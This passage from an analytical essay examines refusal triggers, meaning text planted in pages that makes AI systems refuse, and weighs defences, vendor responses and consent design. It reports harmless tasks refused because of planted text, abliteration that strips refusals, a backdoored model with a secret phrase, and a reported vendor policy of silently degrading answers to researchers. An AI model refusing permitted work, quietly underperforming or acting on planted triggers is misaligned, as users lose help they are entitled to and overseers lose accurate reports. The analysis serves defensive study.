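In the full test of nine models, the refusal rate ranged from 42.3% to 85.2% when the stand-in and the target were different models. Documents prepared on Llama 3, a small and fairly old model, blocked GPT-5.2 more often than they blocked Llama 3 itself. By contrast, ImageProtector's changes to photographs, aimed at three models, had no effect on a fourth. Pixel changes exploit the details of one model's parameters, but an apparent risk described in plain language means much the same thing to every model.

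These figures probably overstate how far safety training explains the transfer. GPT-5.2 wrote the documents, judged the replies and was one of the targets, so the documents may have suited it unusually well. When five weaker models wrote the documents from scratch, GPT-5.2 refused between 41.7% and 65.7% of questions. The researchers also counted as a refusal any reply in which a model said it couldn't answer. Some of those replies may have been responses to contradictory sources rather than safety refusals.

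The method is a poor fit for someone protecting a homepage because each document targets one question, and the owner doesn't know what people will ask. The method also relies on invented risks, so the owner would have to publish falsehoods about themselves. Someone could just as easily use it to block a question about a politician's voting record.

### What stops a trigger from working

**The vendor changes the model.** The operator of an AI system doesn't have to do anything, and on a hosted model the change takes effect for everyone at once. It defeats any fixed string the vendor knows about. Explicit commands seem to lose their effect more gradually. In tests by Li and colleagues, an older method that plants a command about a dangerous subject blocked Llama 3 8B on 74.8% of questions but GPT-5.2 on only 5.6%. A method that adds an optimised string of odd text blocked them on 63.7% and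 21.5%, respectively. The two models differ in size as well as age, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of newer training.

A vendor can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A photograph altered for LLaVA-1.5 should therefore keep working against anyone who still runs LLaVA-1.5, though fewer people will run it as better models appear.

**An intermediary filters the text.** Removing a known string is easy, and Frichette advises developers to filter retrieved documents and tool output as well as users' messages. Commands vary more, so an operator needs a classifier to find them. Li and colleagues tried Prompt-Guard, a small detector from Meta, on new documents before they entered the collection. One existing method puts an order to refuse inside a safety warning. It blocked GPT-5.2 on 87.7% of one set of questions without the detector and on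 none with it. Documents that contained no orders blocked 76% with the detector, down from 94.5%.

Filtering can also increase refusals. When the researchers instead ran the detector on search results just before the model answered, refusals on another set of questions rose slightly, from 68.5% to 71.2%. They suggest that such filters sometimes remove legitimate documents and leave the planted one in place.

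**A detector finds hidden text.** Many notices and commands are invisible to human readers, which gives an operator another way to spot them. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a program that compares the text stored in a PDF or web page with what a person would see:

1. It searches the stored text for passages that resemble known instructions to AI systems.
2. It makes a picture of the part of the page where each passage should appear.
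3. It reads the words in the picture with optical character recognition (OCR), the technology that turns scanned pages into text.
4. It reports any suspicious words that are in the stored text but missing from the picture.

This works however the author hid the text, whether in white letters, in a tiny font or beyond the edge of the page. Murray ran the program on 3,402 documents. It found hidden instructions in all 26 documents made for the test and in all 113 real ones that contained them. It did not flag six others whose instructions were visible. It flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, all wrongly, a false alarm rate of about 0.092%.

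The perfect detection rate may be inflated, because Murray found many of the real documents by searching for phrases similar to those the program looks for. The program's default list has ten phrases, mostly about reviewing papers, hiring candidates and overriding earlier instructions, so it could well miss a politely worded privacy notice. An operator could add phrases, but an owner can avoid the check altogether by making the notice visible.

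The program is also slow. On a 2021 laptop, it took about 44 seconds per document on the mixed set of real documents and 68 seconds per conference paper. At 44 seconds each, a million pages would take one such laptop more than 500 days. An operator could greatly reduce that time by checking only the pages that cause a refusal.

**The operator retries or switches models.** Retrying takes one more request and can help when a model refuses only some of the time. Switching can defeat any kind of planted content if the second model doesn't react the same way. If the planted content is alarming text about biology, the operator has many models to try. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models and found that the least cautious refused under 10% of dangerous queries and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Many of the models that seldom refused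 were older or smaller, so switching may mean accepting a worse answer.

This range seems to conflict with the high transfer rates that Li and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible if developers broadly agree on which subjects are dangerous and set very different thresholds for refusing. SecureBio also asked the models dangerous questions directly, which differs from asking a harmless question about a document that describes a risk.

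Switching between two cautious models helps less. In the transfer tests, documents prepared on DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked GPT-5.2 on 76.3% of questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 64.4%. If the two models' refusals were unrelated, both would refuse on about

0.763 × 0.644 ≈ 49%

of questions. They probably refuse many of the same ones, so the real figure is likely to be somewhere between 49% and 64%.

Some vendors now make the switch themselves, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would extend this visible switch to another group of flagged requests (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). It had kept the safeguards for that group invisible, partly because people can probe visible ones. Visibility also matters for triggers, because anyone writing one needs to see whether it worked.

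**The operator uses a model altered not to refuse.** ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes abliteration, a change to an open-weight model's parameters that takes little compute and removes most of the model's tendency to refuse. People have published abliterated versions of most popular open-weight models. An operator who runs one also avoids the separate classifiers that vendors place around hosted models, so alarming text should have little effect. The altered Llama 3 that Xue and colleagues started with complied with 80% to 86% of harmful requests.

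The main drawback is the risk of running a stranger's modified model. For under $50, ProjectDiscovery built a model that behaved normally in 50 ordinary tests but ran a hidden command in all 50 tests that included a secret phrase. The company sells security products, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger, but the demonstration is hard to dismiss. A stalker with one photograph may not care about this risk, but a business that handles customers' files should.

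Altering a model's safety training is less certain to defeat planted content that doesn't depend on that training. The model may still follow a homepage notice as an instruction. An altered photograph might also keep working, since training LLaVA-1.5 specifically to ignore such changes only partly succeeded.

An operator may not need a language model to collect personal data. In a footnote, *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* points out that alarming text probably does little against conventional security software. The same should be true of conventional scrapers. A simple program can collect every email address and phone number on a page without reacting to the other text, although it can't infer someone's income from their posts.

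### Whether vendors can close the gap

There is a good argument that refusal triggers can't last, because vendors have to deal with malicious uses of them. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reports on spyware that, like the script ESET described, uses a comment to deter AI scanners. Its comment contains fake system instructions as well as text about nuclear and biological weapons. No security company will accept this for long. A vendor that fixes the problem will probably also make similar text on personal homepages less effective, even if it doesn't object to that use.

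One argument that triggers will last is that a system that must refuse real dangers has to draw a line somewhere, and an author can always write text that falls on the wrong side of it. Results from Xue and colleagues give this some support. With their matched examples, the model refused 21.11% of everyday requests and complied with 7.95% of harmful ones. With their most heavily reworded examples, it complied with only 4.23% of harmful requests but refused 60.34% of everyday ones. None of their settings removed both kinds of error.

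However, this reply assumes that the system checks what it reads, and a system could instead check what it is about to write. Someone who asks what a tracking script does needs an answer about browsers, even if the file also contains a lot of text about poisons. If vendors moved their checks from the input to the output, most alarming text would stop working as a trigger, and the model could still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. This might be difficult in practice, because checking an answer as it appears can mean cutting it off partway, and a vendor may not want its strongest model to process a real weapons document at all.

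The boundary is much harder to remove when the planted text includes a claim that the answer itself would do harm. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that a court order protects a person's identity. A model that accepts every such claim is easy to block, but one that ignores them all will sometimes reveal the address of somebody with a real order, because it usually can't check with the court. Better understanding of context helps a model recognise that a poison recipe is irrelevant to a browser script, but it doesn't help it judge whether a plausible document is genuine. The reply is therefore strongest for personal data, where harmless and harmful questions can have exactly the same answer.

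Vendors will probably defeat most individual triggers, but not the method itself. Anthropic's test string no longer works. But people were planting content to disrupt AI analysis by early 2025, and the method still worked on one of OpenAI's strongest models in October 2026. As crude commands stopped working, researchers found that ordinary prose without commands could block the same models.

For someone protecting personal data, how long each trigger works matters more. A home address may stay sensitive for decades, and anyone who saved the page can keep it until a model ignores the trigger, as they can with cloaked pictures.

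## Designing refusals and consent

When an AI system stops at a page, the user often can't tell whether their own question was dangerous, something on the page looked dangerous, or the page's owner didn't want AI systems to read it. Vendors could clear up much of this confusion without deciding how far to respect owners' wishes, which is a harder question.

### Three meanings of a refusal

Suppose Ana reviews a Lisbon restaurant on a blog page that also mentions her street. She has added a decoy passage about making a poison and a sentence asking AI systems not to use the page. When Ben asks an assistant to summarise the review, he may get a safety notice that mentions neither Ana's objection nor the poison.

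A system that kept the three meanings apart could work like this:

1. It checks Ben's request without the page and finds it harmless.
2. It checks the page and finds the passage about poison. Ben's question doesn't depend on that passage, so the system sets it aside.
3. It finds Ana's sentence, records it as an objection and follows the vendor's policy on objections.
4. If that policy allows an answer, it checks the draft, which should contain the restaurant but no poison and no street.

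| What the refusal means | What the user should see | What should happen to the data |
|---|---|---|
| This request is dangerous | Which kind of help isn't available | The vendor may keep it for review |
| This material looks dangerous | Which page caused the problem, and whatever help is still possible | It shouldn't count against the user |
| This person objects | That the owner doesn't want AI systems to use the page, with a link to it | The vendor should delete its copy of the page |

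The last column matters because vendors may treat flagged chats differently from ordinary ones. Anthropic's notice about how it trains its models lists inputs and outputs "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" among its sources of training data. If a stop caused by planted text counts as such a violation, Ana's decoy could help put her street into a future model's training data.

Developers who use Claude already receive a policy category with each refusal. A second field could show whether the problem was in the user's message, a fetched page or an earlier turn.

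### Judging the request apart from the material

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, includes two questions about a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre (OpenAI, 2025). The model should calculate the bomb's volume if that is all the user asks for, but refuse if the user wants to build the bomb and needs to know how much explosive to buy, although the calculation is the same. OpenAI reasons that mentioning a bomb doesn't by itself show harmful intent. A mention of poison on a page Ben didn't write is even weaker evidence that he intends harm.

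This approach would have helped veritas, whose request to explain a script was harmless without the planted text. But people with bad intentions could put the dangerous part of a request in a document and then ask the model to fill in a missing step, which would look innocent on its own.

OpenAI's rule for material that users supply limits this problem. The model may summarise, translate or reformat dangerous text the user has pasted in, but it may not add missing details or correct the instructions. To apply that rule, a system has to check the answer as well as the request, which takes more time and computing.

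Refusing based on the question itself is probably the most useful design choice for personal data. OpenAI wants its models to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. If Ben asked where Ana lives, the model could refuse because of what he asked, even if Ana had never heard of refusal triggers. This would work less well against indirect questions, such as which restaurants Ana seems to walk to.

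### Declining one part of a task

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to contact a company's employees about a partnership and asks for their email addresses, home addresses and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to refuse outright or to try to find everything the user asked for.

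When local law requires a model to leave something out, OpenAI also requires the reply to state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The same rule would suit Ben, who could get his summary with a line explaining that the page also contained an unrelated passage about poison.

It suits Ana less well. If the assistant tells a stranger who is looking for her that it left out a home address, the stranger knows to open the page. A vaguer statement, that the reply omits some personal details, would still be honest but would help the stranger less.

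Partial refusals also need tools that can pick out the passage to omit. A classifier that gives a whole page one score can only stop the reply or let it through. And sometimes the suspicious part is the one the user needs, as it was for veritas, who wanted to know what the whole script did.

### Telling the user what caused the stop

In one example from the 2025 Spec, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the instruction and ask whether the user meant it. The user then has the summary and knows where the problem is. A similar message about the Wikipedia talk page could have kept the operator of the banned agent from removing a harmless goal.

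Anthropic's experience in June 2026 provides some evidence on whether to disclose limits. For Fable 5, the company's policy was to detect requests aimed at developing advanced language models and make its answers less effective without telling the user. The policy appeared in the system card, a technical document published with the model, and caused an outcry. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It would now visibly switch flagged requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and give developers a reason for each refusal.

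Anthropic also said it had chosen secrecy because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which had let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

This is fairly good evidence that users object strongly to silent limits, since Anthropic knew the advantages of secrecy but gave it up within days of the outcry. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Anthropic's statement included no figures on how well either approach worked. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction entirely.

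If Anthropic is right that visible safeguards have to be broader, they will probably also catch more harmless material, including decoys. Disclosure also helps people who plant triggers refine them. But they can already learn most of what they need from seeing a chat stop, so naming the page would help confused users much more than attackers.

Under the June change, users learn that a safeguard acted, but a notice that the model was switched doesn't necessarily identify the page responsible. OpenAI's October 2026 Spec comes closer to requiring that the page be identified. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should fully and accurately answer questions about how it used context, such as memories and files. It would be a small step for the model to volunteer that information when a page has stopped it.

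### Dropping the source and carrying on

An assistant may read dozens of pages to answer one question. Suppose that one page in 200 contains something that would trigger a refusal, and that a research task needs 40 pages. If a single trigger stops the whole task, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − 1/200)^40 ≈ 18%

If the system instead drops the page and continues, it loses an average of one page every five tasks. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why agents that read a lot need some way to continue.

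Frichette suggests several ways for software to handle a model's refusal, such as showing a saved answer, applying a fixed rule or passing the task to a person. Developers can also set an alert for a sudden rise in refusals and isolate any session with repeated refusals.

A system can drop the whole page or only the suspicious passage. If it drops the whole page, Ana, the owner, gets what she wanted, and Ben has to look elsewhere. If it drops only the decoy, Ben gets his summary, but Ana's street is still in the text the model reads. An engineer who makes this choice to improve reliability may therefore also be deciding whether Ana's objection has any effect.

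Dropping whole pages also gives people a new way to hide others' work. A restaurant owner who disliked Ana's review could plant a decoy in a comment below it, and assistants would leave the review out of their answers. To limit this, a system could treat comments separately from the rest of the page and tell users which pages it had dropped. Neither measure helps when the whole task depends on that page, as it did with the fingerprinting script.

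### Keeping test functions away from outside text

Anthropic's test string caused trouble because it worked anywhere in the text Claude read. A vendor could instead put the test in the settings a developer sends with each request, where text on a web page can't trigger it. It could also give each developer a private string that works only on their own account.

Developers would lose very little, because a setting could produce the same interrupted replies as the string. The setting wouldn't test whether the software can find the one bad document in a long record, so developers would still need some realistic test pages. This is the easiest of the changes to recommend, although with only a setting, Aphyr would have had no refusal trigger to put on the blog.

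### What the companies' published rules require

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, but the order in which models rank instructions is "fundamentally unchanged", according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The 2025 version ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its system messages, developers' instructions and users' instructions. Web pages, files, images and quoted text have "no authority by default", so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk.

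Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, has a similar rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to act for the user.

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, a model doesn't have to obey a sentence on a homepage that tells it to refuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped at a notice about computer-misuse law, including when its task was harmless. Some of these cases therefore look like mistakes by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to enforce law or morality on their own initiative. Anthropic warns Claude that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

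OpenAI makes a partial exception for coding. A user who asks an assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the project's AGENTS.md file, so the 2025 Spec treats the user as having given that file some authority. That makes AGENTS.md a good place for the no-agents.md notice. But the user presumably wanted the file to guide the work and may not have expected it to forbid the work. OpenAI wants the model to ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, and asking would be sensible here too.

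Both companies also want their models to consider people other than the user. Anthropic distinguishes between principals, whom Claude acts for, and others whose interests should still count. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. OpenAI's 2025 Spec asks models to consider third parties' likely preferences when interpreting instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version's values include care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for relevant social norms. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI now emphasizes the exposure of private information more when it explains why it has fixed rules.

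The October 2026 Spec also uses the idea of "contextual integrity", that information suitable in one setting may be out of place in another. In the example Cornelißen describes, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model mustn't reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The idea could apply equally to Ana, who mentioned her street in a restaurant review and didn't expect it to appear in a profile of her. But OpenAI's example is a much easier case because the person is the model's own user.

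Ana's protection also depends on how her details reach the model. Under the 2025 rules, a model shouldn't follow a link to retrieve private information that it would otherwise refuse to give. But if the user supplies the information, the model can work with it. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets back a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI argues that this adds little risk because the user already has the file. That argument is reasonable for one directory, but less so for someone who uploads a thousand saved web pages and asks for a searchable list, because the list lets them do things the separate pages didn't.

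These documents describe the companies' aims. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic also warns on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may fall short. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec for having obvious answers, so that they teach little about hard cases. A harmless question about a page whose owner has politely asked not to be summarised would be a good hard case to add.

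### Why a system might honour an objection

People who object to live reading have few other ways to say so, because the shared robots.txt signal doesn't cover it. Almost anyone who can edit a page can add a sentence next to the material.

The objection can also be stated clearly. A model that can summarise a legal contract can interpret "please don't use this page", so its vendor can hardly argue that the request needs a special format. This argument applies only to written notices.

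Honouring the objection often inconveniences the user only slightly. Ben can open Ana's review and read it himself in two minutes. A considerate human assistant who found such a note might well mention it before passing on the contents, and OpenAI wants its models to follow relevant social norms.

### Why it might not

A model usually can't tell who wrote a notice. Fetterman describes a malicious script with a comment telling AI systems that the file is harmless and needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. If models respected every request not to read something, criminals would copy that request just as readily.

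However, the lack of proof of who wrote a notice may matter less than it seems. Several large companies have promised to honour objections to training in robots.txt files, even though those files don't identify their authors either. A notice in a page's main code comes from the same server as the robots.txt file, so the evidence of who wrote it is about as good, except on sites where strangers can post.

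A more important difference is that when an assistant refuses to read a page, a particular user loses help they wanted at that moment, whereas hardly anyone will notice if a company leaves one page out of a training set. A landlord could add a notice to the tenancy agreement on its website that makes tenants' assistants refuse to explain the terms. A politician could do the same with a voting record, and the company behind a tracking script could deter researchers without mentioning poison.

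Refusals also hurt some users more than others. Ben can read the review himself, but a blind user may depend on an assistant to describe a photograph, and someone who doesn't read Portuguese may need it to translate the page. None of them agreed to Ana's terms, and the assistant is supposed to be working for them. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, where Claude should be considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. Refusing outright because of Ana's notice looks more like representing hers.

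These objections are strong against letting a notice block a whole page, but much weaker against a narrower request. If Ana asks AI systems not to repeat her street, Ben still has everything he needs to choose a restaurant. Even if an impostor wrote the request, the assistant would only omit a private person's address, which it should be careful with anyway. A sensible rule would require more proof when a false request could do more harm. A request to omit a private person's contact details would need no proof, while a request to ignore a whole page should at least come from the site's owner. A landlord should not be able to stop tenants from getting help with their own agreement, whatever proof the landlord provides.

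### A separate signal for live reading

One possible compromise is an official signal for live reading, with some proof of who set it and exceptions for uses that serve the public. Parts of this already exist:

- Microsoft's planned control for AI search answers and Keller and Thomson's draft vocabulary each cover some live reading.
- Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy, published in September 2025, adds separate preferences to robots.txt for search, AI training and "ai-input", which covers the use of a page in a live answer.
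- The Creator Assertions Working Group, which develops standards for labelling media files, has a format for attaching a signed statement to a picture. It has separate entries for training a model and for giving the picture to a finished one.

The signed statement is the closest to an authenticated objection, and unlike robots.txt it can stay attached to a photograph. But many sites strip such labels when people upload pictures, and the signer may be the photographer, not the person in the picture.

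With a working signal, an assistant would check for an objection before it fetched Ana's page. If it found one, it would tell Ben that the owner doesn't allow AI systems to read the page, and give him the link. Ben would get an accurate explanation, and Ana's street would never reach the model.

The exceptions are harder to design. If they depend on who the user is, someone has to check that a person is blind or that a researcher is genuine, and a stalker could claim to be either. Basing them on the task would be more practical. An assistant could always read a page aloud, translate it or describe a picture, since this gives the user roughly what any other visitor would get. The signal would block tasks such as compiling a profile of someone or working out where they took a photograph. Security analysis of code and explanations of contracts or public records could also be exempt. A stranger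 could still get someone's address by having a page read aloud, but they could also get it by reading the page themselves.

Requiring proof of identity creates a risk for the people it is meant to protect. A central register of people who don't want AI systems to reveal their addresses would be very attractive to anyone looking for those addresses. Proving control of the page should be enough for most purposes, but this doesn't help people whose details are on someone else's site.

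Companies might also overuse the signal. If hosting platforms switched it on for every customer, assistants would lose access to much of the web, and vendors would have good reason to stop honouring it. If it were off by default, most people who might want it would never find it, as happened with the switch that Squarespace offers artists. Asking people clearly when they create a personal site would probably work better than either default.

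### If triggers stop working and nothing replaces them

Vendors will probably disable triggers that criminals also use. Objectors would then lose whatever protection the triggers gave them, which was brief and partial for bloggers who used Anthropic's test string. Bloggers who control a server would lose little, because they can get better protection by blocking the robots that fetch pages for users.

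Once page text can no longer stop a model, people without a server lose more than people with one, because a notice or a trigger may be the only thing they can add to a profile or a post. Objectors as a group also lose some bargaining power. A trigger that interrupts thousands of chats gives a vendor a reason to find out what the people planting it want, much as Nightshade's developers hoped to make ignoring artists expensive. If the trigger no longer works, vendors lose almost nothing by ignoring those people.

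So there is a good case for offering a live-reading signal while removing triggers. A first step wouldn't require a new standard. If OpenAI, Google and Perplexity let site owners block live-reading robots through robots.txt, as Anthropic does, Ana could refuse live reading by four major vendors with a few lines of text. Ben would then have to open her review himself, and a blind reader would need an exception that robots.txt can't express.
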